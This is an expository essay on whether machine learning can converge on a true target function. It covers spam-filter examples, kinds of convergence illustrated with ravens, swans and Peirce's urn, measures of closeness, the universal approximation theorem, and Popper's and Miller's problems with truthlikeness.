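# Whether machine learning can converge on a true target function, and what the limits of learning mean for machine knowledge

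## Target functions, learning rules and samples

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies programs that improve at a task by processing examples of it. In the version that theorists have studied most, each example pairs an input, such as an email, with a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". The program, or learner, uses a finite number of examples to produce a function that assigns a label to every input, including inputs not among the examples. Learning theory is the mathematical study of when that function can be trusted. Its best-known branch, statistical learning theory, began in Russia in the 1960s, and *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) describes the motive as philosophical as much as practical, since the aim was to find out what allows anyone to draw valid conclusions from empirical data.

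One form of that question is whether a learner given an endless supply of labelled examples would eventually arrive at the true function, or at least get closer and closer to it. The answer depends on what "true function" means, where the examples come from and which guesses the learner may make, so these need to be specified first.

### A filter with four features

*Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, introduces the subject with a spam filter, and a toy version shows every part of the set-up. In this version, the filter records only four yes-or-no facts about an email: whether the sender is a stranger, whether the text contains a link, whether it mentions money, and whether the subject line is in capitals. Emails with the same four answers count as the same message, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible messages. A filter labels each message as spam or not spam, so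 there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible filters.

We assume for now that exactly one of these filters is right. That filter is the target function, f\*, the true function from inputs to labels that the learner tries to find. In our example, a message is spam exactly when it contains a link and mentions money, so four of the sixteen messages are spam. The learner is given only a sample, a finite list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) in which every label is correct, so that yᵢ = f\*(xᵢ).

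A learning rule turns samples into guesses. Since a sample can have any size, the rule is a sequence of maps A₁, A₂, A₃, …, where Aₙ takes n labelled examples and returns a filter. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (Hanneke, 2017) uses essentially this definition. A single filter can be right or wrong about a message, but only a sequence of filters can converge, so claims about learning in the long run are claims about rules. The naive rule in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David is to memorise the sample. In the toy problem, this rule gives a message the label it had in the sample, and it might label every new message "not spam".

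A sample alone does not determine how to label the messages outside it. Once 12 different messages are labelled, four remain, and 2⁴ = 16 filters fit the sample perfectly. For each remaining message, eight of those filters answer "spam" and eight "not spam". Chan (2020), in *Is Learning Feasible?*, a lecture at Purdue University, makes the same point with three features, eight inputs and 256 functions. After six inputs are labelled, four functions still fit. One of them is positive when exactly one feature is present, and another is positive when an odd number are. These two agree on all six labelled inputs but disagree on the input that has all three features. Chan concludes that under these conditions the learner does no better than random guessing. Lin, in *Feasibility of Learning*, imagines an "adversarial teacher" who can call any answer about a new input wrong, because some function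 that fits the data always gives the opposite answer.

The argument assumes that the guess must be right on every input and that the target may be any function. Learning theorists usually relax one or both of these assumptions.

The notion of error relaxes the demand for a right answer everywhere. Suppose emails arrive according to some probability distribution, which fixes how often each message occurs. The error of a filter g is the probability that g mislabels a new email from the same distribution as the sample:

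err(g) = P(g(x) ≠ y).

The guess "spam whenever there is a link" disagrees with f\* on the four messages that have a link and no mention of money. If all sixteen messages are equally common, its error is 4/16, or 25 percent. If those four make up only 2 percent of the mail, its error is 2 percent. Error therefore depends on both the filter and the distribution of mail, so a learner that does not know the distribution cannot compute it. The learner can compute the training error, which is the share of the sample that the filter gets wrong, but for the memorising rule that share is zero no matter how the rule classifies new messages.

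A hypothesis class is the set of functions from which the guess has to come, or to which the theorist assumes the target belongs. One class for the toy problem contains the filters of the form "spam exactly when all of these features are present", with one filter for each choice of features. It has only 16 filters, including the one that requires no features and so labels everything spam. If the target is in this class, the labels of the four messages that lack exactly one feature each are enough to identify it, because such a message is spam exactly when the missing feature is not required. Without the restriction to this class, the same four labels leave 2¹² = 4,096 of the 65,536 filters as candidates.

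Using a small class is safe only if it contains the target, a condition called realizability. Ben David (2024) states his basic guarantee under this assumption, then relaxes the assumption to be more realistic. Suppose the true rule were "spam when there is a link or a mention of money". No filter in the small class can express that "or". If all messages are equally common, the lowest error in the class is 25 percent, which labelling everything spam achieves, and more data cannot reduce it. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf split the shortfall of a guess into two parts. The approximation error is how far the best function in the class falls short of the best function of all. The estimation error is how far the guess falls short of the best function in the class, and it comes from having only a finite sample. A larger class shrinks the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error.

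### Noisy labels

So far every label has been correct. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give two reasons why labels vary in practice. People who sort emails by hand make mistakes, and the recorded features may not determine the label. If 60 percent of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, anyone who predicts sex from height alone will be wrong about at least 40 percent of people of that height. Abu-Mostafa's lectures at the California Institute of Technology give the example of two credit-card customers with identical records who later behave differently. The four-feature filter has the same problem, because a fraudulent email and an honest invoice from a new plumber can match on all four features.

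The target then has to be a probability distribution over labels for each input, P(y | x), rather than a single label. Write η(x) for the probability that message x is spam. A filter does best on x by choosing the more likely label, which is "spam" if η(x) is at least one half and "not spam" otherwise. The Bayes classifier does this for every message, and its error, called the Bayes error, is the lowest that any function can have. Lin's *Noise and Error* describes a label that takes one value with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3 as an ideal label plus noise that flips it 30 percent of the time. A noise-free target is the special case in which every such probability is 0 or 1, so the Bayes error is zero.

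Suppose again that the target is "link and money" and all messages are equally common, but that one label in ten, at random, is wrong. The function f\* now errs on 10 percent of new emails, which is the Bayes error. A filter that disagrees with f\* on a share d of the mail has error 0.9d + 0.1(1 − d) = 0.1 + 0.8d, so the error of the link-only filter, with d = 0.25, rises from 25 percent to 30 percent. A rule that memorises, copying the label of the latest identical email, errs when exactly one of the two labels, old or new, is wrong. This happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the error is still 18 percent after a million emails. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf do the same calculation for the rule that copies the label of the nearest example. A majority vote over all earlier copies of the message would bring the error down towards 10 percent.

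Noise also makes the word "target" ambiguous. The target can be the best label for each message or the probability η(x), depending on how error is measured. Lin gives an example in which the outcomes 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The best single answer is 2 if only exact matches count, and 1.9 if the penalty is the squared distance from the outcome. Learning the probability is more demanding than learning the best label, because a filter that estimates the chance of spam at 0.6 when it is really 0.9 still picks the best label.

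### Where the data come from

These calculations all assume that the emails are an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") sample, meaning that each example is drawn independently from one unchanging probability distribution. The learner need not know which distribution it is. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf find the assumption safe for handwritten digits from many different writers, but badly wrong for drug discovery, where researchers hand-pick the few compounds they can afford to test. When the assumption holds, a message that makes up 1 percent of the mail has a chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 1 in 23,000, of being absent from a sample of 1,000. Messages missing from the sample are therefore probably rare, and mistakes about rare messages add little to the error.

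Spammers, however, change their messages to get past the filter. In the extreme case, an adversary knows the learning rule and picks the examples one at a time, in any order. There is then no distribution with which to define error as above, so theorists count mistakes instead. Hanneke cites work on such arbitrary sequences going back to Littlestone in 1988. In the noise-free toy problem, an adversary free to settle on any target can force 16 mistakes by presenting each message once and declaring each guess wrong, but can force no more than 16 against a rule that memorises. If the target has to be one of the 16 "all of these features" filters, the learner can take a majority vote among the filters that still fit the labels. It will then make at most four mistakes, since each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining filters.

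Weather is a single sequence in which each day depends on the days before, though nobody chooses it to mislead the learner. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses rain as its example. The target is the true probability, meaning the objective chance of rain tomorrow given everything that has happened in the world up to today. Each day happens only once, and whether or not it rains, the outcome is compatible with a chance of 30 percent or of 80 percent. The record of past weather therefore never contains a value of the target.

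Hanneke also lets the inputs follow any random process, though he keeps f\* fixed and the labels noise-free. Instead of the error, he uses the average loss (how far predicted labels are from the true ones) over the next t inputs as t grows without bound. Because this average may not converge, he takes the highest level to which it keeps returning. For i.i.d. data, this equals the ordinary error with probability one. Under some processes, no rule succeeds for every target. Hanneke argues that no statistical test, even with ever more data, can reliably determine whether a given process is one of these, so the possibility of learning has to be assumed.

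### Unlimited data and three questions

No learner ever has infinitely many examples. The noise-free toy problem does not require them, because a learner that has seen all 16 messages has nothing left to learn. But real emails can be any length, so no finite sample can include every possible input. Theorists let the sample grow without bound because if no rule can learn a target from unlimited data, none can learn it from a thousand examples or a trillion. Otherwise, a learner with unlimited data could succeed by using only that many examples and ignoring the rest. However, a rule that is certain to succeed eventually may still be useless at every sample size anyone will ever collect.

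Hanneke applies a similar idea to choosing a learning rule. He looks for a rule that succeeds under every process where at least one rule can succeed. If such a rule fails under some process, every other rule would have failed too.

This set-up raises three questions: when a learning rule can reach the target, in some sense of "reach"; when reaching it is provably impossible; and whether a machine can still approximate a target it cannot reach. *A Theory of Machine Learning* (Kim and Kang, 2024) answers no to the third, arguing that if machines cannot learn a true probability even from infinitely many samples, they cannot evaluate any guess from a finite sample as a good or bad approximation to it. Kim and Kang's 2026 restatement allows that a guess may happen to be close, but holds that there is some distance within which no machine can establish that the guess lies.

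## What it means to converge to the truth

A learning rule can reach its target in several senses, and a problem that rules out one of them may allow another. In the late nineteenth century, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce began judging methods of inquiry by whether they eventually reach the truth. He imagined a Greek who has seen the tide rise every half-day and accepts that it always will. Peirce held that the only justification for this is that the Greek's method, "persisted in, must eventually correct any error that it leads us into". The philosopher Hanti Lin (2024) emphasizes the word "must" in *Convergence to the Truth*. A method has to find the truth in every possible world that fits the inquirer's background assumptions, not just in the actual world, because the inquirer does not know which of those worlds is actual.

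A world here is one complete way things might be. The noise-free spam problem had 65,536 worlds, one for each filter that might be correct. We can use worlds to define four kinds of convergence, from strongest to weakest.

| Kind of convergence | Definition | A problem that allows it but nothing higher in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | There is a sample size n such that, in every world, the guess is true from n observations onwards | Labelling sixteen messages, when the learner sees each one once |
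| Pointwise with stability | In every world there is an n from which the guess is true, and the rule never drops a true guess | Are all ravens black? |
| Pointwise | In every world there is an n from which the guess is true | Are all but finitely many swans white, or all but finitely many black? |
| Statistical consistency | In every world, for any chosen closeness and any probability below one, there is an n from which the guess is that close with at least that probability | What proportion of the balls in an urn is white? |

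Uniform and pointwise convergence differ only in the order of "there is" and "every". Uniform convergence means that there is a sample size n that is large enough for every world, whereas pointwise convergence means that for every world there is a large enough sample size, which may differ between worlds. Stability is a separate requirement, but a rule that converges uniformly can easily meet it by giving no answer until observation n.

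### Are all ravens black?

Suppose an inquirer wants to know whether all ravens are black. She examines them one at a time and assumes that a non-black raven, if there is one, will turn up sooner or later. Either every raven she sees is black, or the first exception is raven 1, or raven 2, and so on without end. After each raven, she follows a rule to answer "yes", "no" or "no opinion". If her rule is ordinary induction, she answers "yes" as long as every raven so far has been black, and "no" from the first exception onwards.

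No rule can converge uniformly on this problem, because no fixed number of ravens is enough to guarantee a true answer in every world. For any n, an inquirer who has seen n black ravens may be in the world where all ravens are black or in a world where raven n + 1 is white. The data so far are the same in both, so the rule gives the same answer in both, and that answer is false in one of them.

Ordinary induction does converge pointwise. If all ravens are black, its answer is true from the first raven. If the first exception is raven k, its answer is true from raven k onwards, and k can be any number. The rule is also stable. If "yes" is true, no exception ever appears to change the answer. The rule answers "no" only after an exception has proved that not all ravens are black.

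Pointwise convergence alone permits stranger rules, such as one that answers "no" after exactly ten black ravens and otherwise follows ordinary induction. This rule still converges in every world. But if the first white raven is number 20, the rule gives the true answer at raven 10, drops it at raven 11 and returns to it at raven 20.

For some questions, no convergent rule is stable. Oliver Schulte, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), describes an inquirer who knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. A rule can converge pointwise by switching its answer whenever more than 70 percent of the swans so far have the other colour. But if the first swans are all white, any convergent rule must eventually answer "white", because every swan might be white. If the swans after that are all black, it must eventually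 answer "black", because all the remaining swans might be black. If every later swan is white, then "white" was the true answer, and the rule dropped it after giving it.

Convergence to the truth also depends on the assumption that exceptions turn up. If a white raven could stay hidden forever, a world with such a raven would produce the same observations as a world with none, so a rule that converged to the truth in one would fail in the other. Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, responds by lowering the standard to convergence in "almost every" world, in a topological sense. He proves that if a rule must also be stable and succeed in as large a set of worlds as possible, only rules that follow ordinary induction qualify.

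### No signal of success

With uniform convergence, the inquirer knows she has the truth once she has made n observations. Pointwise convergence gives no such signal. If all ravens are black, ordinary induction is right from the start, but after a million black ravens the inquirer has the same evidence she would have if the next one were white. Schulte makes this point with a phrase from William James, that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. The inquirer can be certain that her rule will eventually settle on the truth without ever being certain that its current answer is true.

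Some answers can be proved. In the raven problem, a white raven establishes "no", but nothing can establish "yes". In the swan problem, neither answer can be established, because any finite number of swans of either colour may be the exceptions. The encyclopedia's supplement *Basic Formal Definitions* defines the convergence time as the earliest point from which a rule keeps the same answer. This time is a definite number in every world where the rule converges, but the inquirer would generally need to know which world she is in to work it out.

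When the target is a function with infinitely many inputs, the order of the quantifiers matters in another way. Kelly and Glymour (1989), in *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth*, distinguish converging to the complete truth all at once from eventually settling each sentence of a language. Similarly, suppose a spam filter memorises its sample and labels every new email "not spam". If the labels in its sample are always correct and every possible email eventually arrives, the filter will label each email correctly from some time onwards. But if infinitely many possible emails are spam, it will never label every possible email correctly at the same time.

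### Peirce's urn

In 1878 Peirce took up the statistical problem of finding p, the proportion of white balls in an urn that holds an unknown number of black and white balls. The inquirer repeatedly draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back.

No number of draws can guarantee the exact value of p. Unless all the balls have the same colour, every finite sequence has some chance of occurring. Ten white balls in a row can come from an urn that is 99 percent white or from one that is 1 percent white. A rule gives one answer to that sequence, so it is wrong for every other value of p. An urn that is half white could even produce an endless run of white balls, although the probability of this is zero.

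Peirce therefore asked only for statistical consistency, and the observed proportion of white balls, written p̂, achieves it by the law of large numbers. Hoeffding's inequality says how many draws are enough. For n independent draws,

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The right-hand side is at most δ when n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). For a guess within 0.05 of the truth at 95 percent confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, and the formula gives 3.689 / 0.005 = 737.8, so 738 draws are enough. Raising the confidence to 99.9 percent takes 1,521 draws. A guess within 0.01 at 95 percent confidence takes 18,445.

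The number of draws does not depend on p, so the same sample size works for every urn, whereas statistical consistency allows a different sample size for each. The guarantee is therefore uniform, although it is only that the guess will probably be close.

There is no such guarantee for the question of whether exactly half the balls in the same urn are white. As *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification* (2012) explains for the similar question of whether a mean is exactly zero, there is typically no way to bound the chance of error at a given sample size across all the possibilities. For any fixed number of draws, a rule that answers "yes" 95 percent of the time when p is one half will wrongly answer "yes" almost as often when p is close enough to one half, because the samples look almost the same. Still, the rule "answer yes when p̂ is within √(ln n / n) of one half"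 converges in probability to the correct answer. When p is one half, its chance of error after n draws is at most 2/n². When p is 0.501, it will usually be wrong until about 17 million draws, and when p is 0.50001, until about 260 billion.

In statistical learning theory, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is a uniform standard because, for a chosen error and confidence, one sample size must work for every target in a class and every distribution. Universal consistency is a pointwise standard because the error must approach the Bayes error under every distribution, but can do so at any pace. The practical advantage of uniformity is that researchers know how large a sample will keep the chance of error low, as *On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data without Any Faithfulness Assumption* (2018) points out. The same paper defines an intermediate standard, which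 requires the chance of error to stay low under small changes to the true distribution. Another, in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026), requires convergence to be uniform outside an event whose probability can be as small as one likes.

A learner can also aim to be probably exact, a standard between certainly exact and probably close, and the urn allows it. Since the urn holds finitely many balls, p is a fraction. One rule lists the fractions as 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on, and guesses the first one within √(ln n / n) of p̂. If three-fifths of the balls are white, this rule will probably guess 1/2 or 2/3 after 738 draws, but after 4,000 it guesses 3/5 with a probability above 99 percent. With probability one, it makes only finitely many wrong guesses. The method fails for a biased coin whose chance of heads may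 be any real number from 0 to 1. A rule makes one guess for each finite sequence of heads and tails. Those sequences can be put in a single list, so the rule's possible guesses can be too, but the real numbers from 0 to 1 cannot. *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) identifies which questions about a mean a computable rule can settle with finitely many errors, and proves that for some questions no such rule exists.

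### Carnap's objection and the reply

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach used convergence to justify induction itself. His rule estimates the frequency of a property in a population by its frequency in a sample. Nobody can guarantee that the observed frequencies will approach a fixed value, but if they do, his rule's estimates will converge to it. Carnap, in *On Inductive Logic* (1945), accepted this as a first step but objected that infinitely many other rules have the same property. One is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates (w + 1)/(n + 2) after w white balls in n draws. After four draws, all white, Reichenbach's rule gives 1 and Laplace's gives 5/6. After 738 draws with 400 white, the two estimates differ by about 0.0001. A rule that gives 0.99 for the first million draws and the observed proportion after that also converges.

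All real decisions rest on finite samples, so a standard that accepts all three rules is little help in choosing between them. Carnap proposed comparing rules by their total winnings over a comprehensive system of bets, but conceded that nobody had yet formulated this comparison exactly.

Lin traces the main reply to a 1965 paper by Hilary Putnam. On this reply, convergence is only a minimum, and a rule should achieve the strongest kind of convergence the problem allows. For the ravens, that is pointwise convergence with stability, which means that the rule never drops a true answer once it has given it. This requirement applies to the whole course of inquiry, but it also restricts what the rule may answer now, because it forbids answering "no" after any run of black ravens. Suppose a rule does answer "no" after such a run. To converge in the world where all ravens are black, it must switch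 to "yes" after seeing enough additional black ravens. But the next raven could then be white, in which case "no" was true all along and the rule dropped a true answer.

The restriction still permits a rule that offers no opinion until it has seen a million black ravens, since that rule is both convergent and stable. Which guesses are forbidden also depends on the further standard one adds to convergence. Schulte illustrates this with a version of Nelson Goodman's puzzle in which either all emeralds are green or they are green up to some point and blue from then on. To change its answer as few times as possible, a rule must adopt "all green" if it generalises after a run of green emeralds, and it then needs at most one change. Stability also allows a rule to predict that the colour will switch at the third emerald, then at the fourth, and finally to settle on "all green", because the rule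 gives up only false answers. Lin states his principle "pending a specification of the correct hierarchy", and without that specification the reply does not establish which of these restrictions an inquirer should accept.

### The reply in statistical problems

In statistics, any sample can mislead, so no informative rule is guaranteed never to drop a true answer. The nearest equivalent is to require that the chance of a true answer never fall as the sample grows. Schulte gives the example of a test with a 90 percent chance of correctly finding a vaccine effective with 1,000 patients but only an 80 percent chance with 1,500. Common statistical tests have this defect, and so does Peirce's estimate. If half the balls are white, two draws give an estimate within 0.05 of the truth half the time, but three draws never do, because the only possible estimates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Konstantin Genin,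 whose work Schulte reports, showed in 2018 that in many problems a method can keep every such fall below a chosen threshold. Genin also showed that this requirement, a weaker statistical version of the stable standard, favours simpler hypotheses.

Statisticians also apply the principle of the strongest achievable standard to samples of a fixed size, where convergence plays no part. In *Frequentist Statistics as Internalist Reliabilism*, Lin (2024) considers testing whether at least half the marbles in an urn are red from only four draws. A test assigns "reject" or "don't reject" to each of the sixteen possible colour sequences, so there are 65,536 possible tests. Among those with at most a 6.25 percent chance of a false rejection, the best test rejects only when all four marbles are non-red, because it has the highest chance of a correct rejection in every world where the hypothesis is false.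 If the hypothesis is that exactly half are red, no test is best in every such world, and statisticians settle for the best within a narrower group. Lin concedes that the ranking of standards is debatable and that some problems may have no unique highest standard.

Curve fitting is the case closest to learning a target function. Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, discusses a theorem that Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1998. A Bayesian learner starts with prior credences, meaning degrees of belief, over possible curves, and updates them as noisy data points arrive. The kth group of curves contains those that are flat on each of 2ᵏ equal pieces of the horizontal axis, so the curves grow more complex as k increases. Under two standard conditions, the learner's credences will concentrate around the true curve, whichever curve that is, only if the prior credence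 in the kth group shrinks faster than 1/k! as k increases. Lin sees this as a justification of Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, that neither of the traditional Bayesian approaches can supply.

But a rate of shrinkage restricts only the far end of the sequence. Multiplying a convergent prior's credence in any finite number of groups by any positive factors leaves it convergent, because the learner's later odds change by at most a fixed factor, which enough data will overcome. A convergent prior can therefore put almost all its credence on curves with 2¹⁰⁰ pieces. Any sample that anyone could collect would contain data points for only a tiny fraction of those pieces, and the learner's guess about the rest would come almost entirely from the prior. So although the stronger standard forbids particular answers today in the raven case, this convergence requirement for curve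 fitting leaves the guess from any feasible sample almost as free as Carnap said it would be.

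## What it means to be close to the target

In Peirce's urn, the target is a single number, and the distance between a guess and the truth is the difference between them. A target function has a value for every input, and a guess may be right about most inputs, slightly wrong about others and badly wrong about a few. To call the guess close, we have to combine these differences into a single measure. A guess can be close by one measure and far off by another, and Hornik (1991) observes in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* that the right measure "varies significantly with the specific problem".

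### Average error, worst-case error and exceptions

The average error of a guess g is the expected gap between g and f\* on an input drawn from some probability distribution:

average error = E|g(x) − f\*(x)|.

If both functions take only the values 0 and 1, standing for "not spam" and "spam", this is the probability of a wrong label, the error used for the noise-free spam filter. Statisticians often average the squared gap instead, which makes large mistakes count for more. The worst-case error is the largest gap at any input or, if no gap is the largest, the smallest number that no gap exceeds:

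worst-case error = sup |g(x) − f\*(x)|.

The average error can never exceed the worst-case error, so a small worst-case error guarantees a small average error under every distribution. A small average error does not guarantee a small worst-case error. Suppose the target is zero for every x between 0 and 1, and the nth guess is also zero except for a triangular spike of height 1 and width 1/n. If all inputs are equally likely, the average error is the area of the spike, 1/(2n), which shrinks to zero as n grows. The worst-case error stays at 1 because the spike's height never changes. At n = 1,000 the average error is 0.0005, which is excellent for predicting typical cases but doesn't help an engineer who needs a controller that is safe at every input. Like the spam filter's error, the average also depends on the distribution. If nine inputs in ten fell exactly on the tip of the spike, it would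 be at least 0.9.

Some theorists of exact learning accept a guess as successful if it is exactly right on all but a finite number of inputs. This standard ignores how large the mistakes are and how often they occur. A spam filter that is wrong about one possible email meets this standard, even if that email makes up 90 percent of the mail. Conversely, a guess that is 0.001 too high everywhere has tiny average and worst-case errors but is never exactly right.

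*Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) uses another measure, under which two functions are close if the probability that they differ significantly is small. Rare errors can then be arbitrarily large. If the spike is n² high and still 1/n wide, the guess differs from the target with probability 1/n, which falls to zero as n grows, while the average error is n/2, which grows without bound.

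All these measures ignore slopes. The guesses sin(n²x)/n, again with a target of zero, stay between −1/n and 1/n, so even the worst-case error goes to zero. But their slope is n cos(n²x), which equals n at x = 0 and so grows without bound as n increases. Hornik mentions robots that learn smooth movements as a case where slopes matter. If x is time in seconds and the function gives the position of a robot's arm in metres, then at n = 100 the arm is always within a centimetre of where it should be, but it shakes about 1,600 times a second and reaches 100 metres per second.

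### Closeness for probabilities

When the target is a probability distribution, a common measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the true probability of each outcome y is P(y) and the guess is Q(y), the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)).

Suppose a forecaster receives a penalty of −ln Q(y) when y happens, where Q(y) is the forecast probability of y, so the penalty is larger for outcomes forecast as less likely. The divergence is the average extra penalty for forecasting Q instead of the true probabilities P, and it is zero only if the two are the same. If the true chance of rain is 50 percent and the forecast is 40 percent, the divergence is about 0.02. A forecast of zero when the true chance is 1 percent is closer in percentage points, but its divergence is infinite because the penalty if it rains is infinite. If the true chance is instead zero and the forecast is 1 percent,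 the divergence is only about 0.01, so the order of P and Q matters.

### The universal approximation theorem

The best-known result about approximation in machine learning concerns neural networks. A network with one hidden layer computes a function of the form

G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_N σ(w_N·x + b_N).

Each term is a hidden unit, which takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function σ, called the activation function. *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Cybenko, 1989) considers sigmoidal activation functions, meaning that σ(t) tends to 1 as t goes to plus infinity and to 0 as t goes to minus infinity. Cybenko proves that for any continuous sigmoidal function σ, any continuous function f on the cube [0, 1]ᵈ and any positive number ε, there are some N, weights and constants such that |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the cube.

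This is a worst-case guarantee, but only for inputs inside the cube, and the theorem puts no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. In 1991, Hornik proved the same guarantee on any closed and bounded set of inputs for any continuous, bounded and non-constant σ, sigmoidal or not. For average error, σ need only be bounded and non-constant, and the target may have jumps as long as its average size is finite. If σ also has a continuous slope, networks can match the slopes of a smooth target as well as its values, which rules out guesses like the shaking robot arm.

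Classification needs closeness on average, because the target jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between classes. A continuous network has to pass through the values in between, so near the jump it is wrong by at least one half. Cybenko proves that the region where the network errs can be made as small in volume as one likes, but notes that this does not guarantee where the region lies, so it could still contain many of the inputs the network receives. Hornik's version avoids this problem because the network can be chosen to suit any given distribution of inputs.

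### Why existence is not learning

Cybenko's proof works by contradiction. If networks could not get close to some continuous function, two standard theorems of analysis would imply that positive and negative charge could be spread over the cube, not zero everywhere, so that the average of every possible hidden unit against the charge is exactly zero. But a unit with very large weights is almost a step, 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. The total charge on each side of every flat boundary would therefore be zero, and Cybenko shows that the charge would then be zero everywhere, which is a contradiction. The argument does not produce a network. Cybenko wrote that he had "focused only on existence", and he suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". Other proofs do construct a network, but a construction that starts from the target function does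 not help a learner who has only a sample of its values.

The theorem guarantees that there are networks close to the function with a spike and networks close to the function that is zero everywhere, but a learner may not be able to tell from its sample which function is the target. If 100 sampled inputs all miss the spike, the two functions produce the same sample, so a learning rule returns the same guess for both. Since the functions differ by 1 at the tip of the spike, that guess has a worst-case error of at least one half for at least one of them.

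In *Expressive Power vs. Learnability* (2024), an entry in his online notebooks, the statistician Cosma Shalizi sets out the steps between approximation and learning. Universal approximation means that some function in the class is close to the target. The next step is to show that the functions with the lowest average loss on the sample converge to the target as the sample grows. An algorithm must then find those functions in a feasible amount of time. The last step is to show that gradient descent, the method engineers use in practice to adjust a network's weights gradually, is such an algorithm. Each step needs its own proof, and Hornik and his co-authors likewise left learning to separate work by White. That work lets the number of hidden units grow with the sample at a controlled rate and proves consistency under that condition.

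A neural network that is close to the target in worst-case error can exist and still be extremely hard to learn. Grohs and Voigtlaender, in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (2021), study functions of d inputs that neural networks approximate well. They prove that any algorithm that uses sampled values, including gradient descent, needs a running time that grows at least as fast as ε⁻ᵈ to guarantee a worst-case error of ε for all such functions. With ten inputs, halving the permitted error multiplies this lower bound by 1,024, even if very small networks could achieve that error. The result assumes that the learner knows only that networks approximate the target well, so further knowledge could make the task easier.

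### Popper's definition of closeness to the truth

The philosopher Karl Popper faced a similar problem with scientific theories. He thought that they are probably all false but that science still makes progress, so he needed a sense in which one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives a simple example. The solar system has eight planets, so "nine planets" and "nine billion planets" are both false, but the first is much closer to the truth.

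Popper's 1963 definition compares the logical consequences of theories. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences and no false ones that B lacks, and the two theories differ in at least one consequence. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another.

Oddie and Cevolani (2022) give the proof in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*. Let A and B both be false, and suppose A has a true consequence a that B lacks. Since A is false, it also has some false consequence f. The statement "a and f" is false and follows from A, but it does not follow from B because B does not imply a. So A cannot have an extra true consequence without an extra false one. Suppose instead that B has a false consequence g that A lacks. The statement "if f then g" counts as true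 in logic because f is false, and it follows from B because g does. It does not follow from A, since A implies f and would then also imply g. So A cannot lack one of B's false consequences without also lacking one of B's true ones.

If we judged closeness to the truth by true consequences alone, as Popper was tempted to do, adding any arbitrary claim to a false theory could bring it closer to the truth. For example, "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than the false claim "there are nine planets".

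### Miller's weather

Tichý proposed counting mistakes about basic features instead. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. The guess "cold, rainy and windy" has one mistake, and "cold, dry and still" has three. Miller replied by describing the same weather with different features. He called weather "Minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or else cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is hot and windy or else cold and still. The true weather is then hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The first guess becomes "cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan", which has three mistakes, and the second becomes "cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan", which has one.

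| Guess | Mistakes about hot, rainy, windy | Mistakes about hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | 1 |

There is no logical reason to prefer Tichý's features to Miller's, even though Miller's look contrived. Someone who grew up with Miller's words could define "rainy" as "hot and Minnesotan, or else neither", which is exactly as complicated as the definition of "Minnesotan" in Tichý's words.

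Miller extended the argument to numerical predictions in *The accuracy of predictions* (1975). *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox* (Eyre, 2023) discusses a simpler version that Popper published. Two quantities have the true values x = 0 and y = 1. One theory predicts 0.1 and 1, and a rival predicts 0.15 and 1.225, so the first theory is closer on both. The same situation can be described with p = y − 2x and q = 2y − 3x, since x and y can be recovered from them. The true values are then 1 and 2. The first theory predicts 0.8 and 1.7, and the rival predicts 0.925 and 2, so the rival is closer on both.

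### How far a loss function answers Miller

A loss function assigns a penalty to every pair of a guess and a true value. Once scientists choose a loss function, they can translate it along with the theories, and the ranking stays the same in every language. If the loss is the squared distance in x and y, the first theory scores 0.01 and the rival about 0.073. Someone who works with p and q gets the same scores by converting back to x and y first. Scientists need to specify the variables because squared distance in p and q gives 0.13 and about 0.006, which reverses the ranking.

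Eyre replies to Miller in this way, deriving the measure of closeness from the likely errors in the observations. These errors change with the variables, so the measure carries over from one language to another and the first theory remains closer in both descriptions. But the measure still depends on which errors one assumes. Eyre grants in *Corroboration and uncertainty* (2024) that a different assumption would reverse the ranking of the weather guesses.

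Some losses are the same in every language without any translation, such as a penalty of 1 for any wrong description of the weather and 0 for the right one. On a single day, this penalty makes all seven wrong descriptions equally bad, as Miller concludes. Over many cases, though, it can rank guesses by how often they are wrong. A spam filter's error rate works this way, and renaming the features of an email does not change it. Renaming the outcomes does not change the Kullback-Leibler divergence either.

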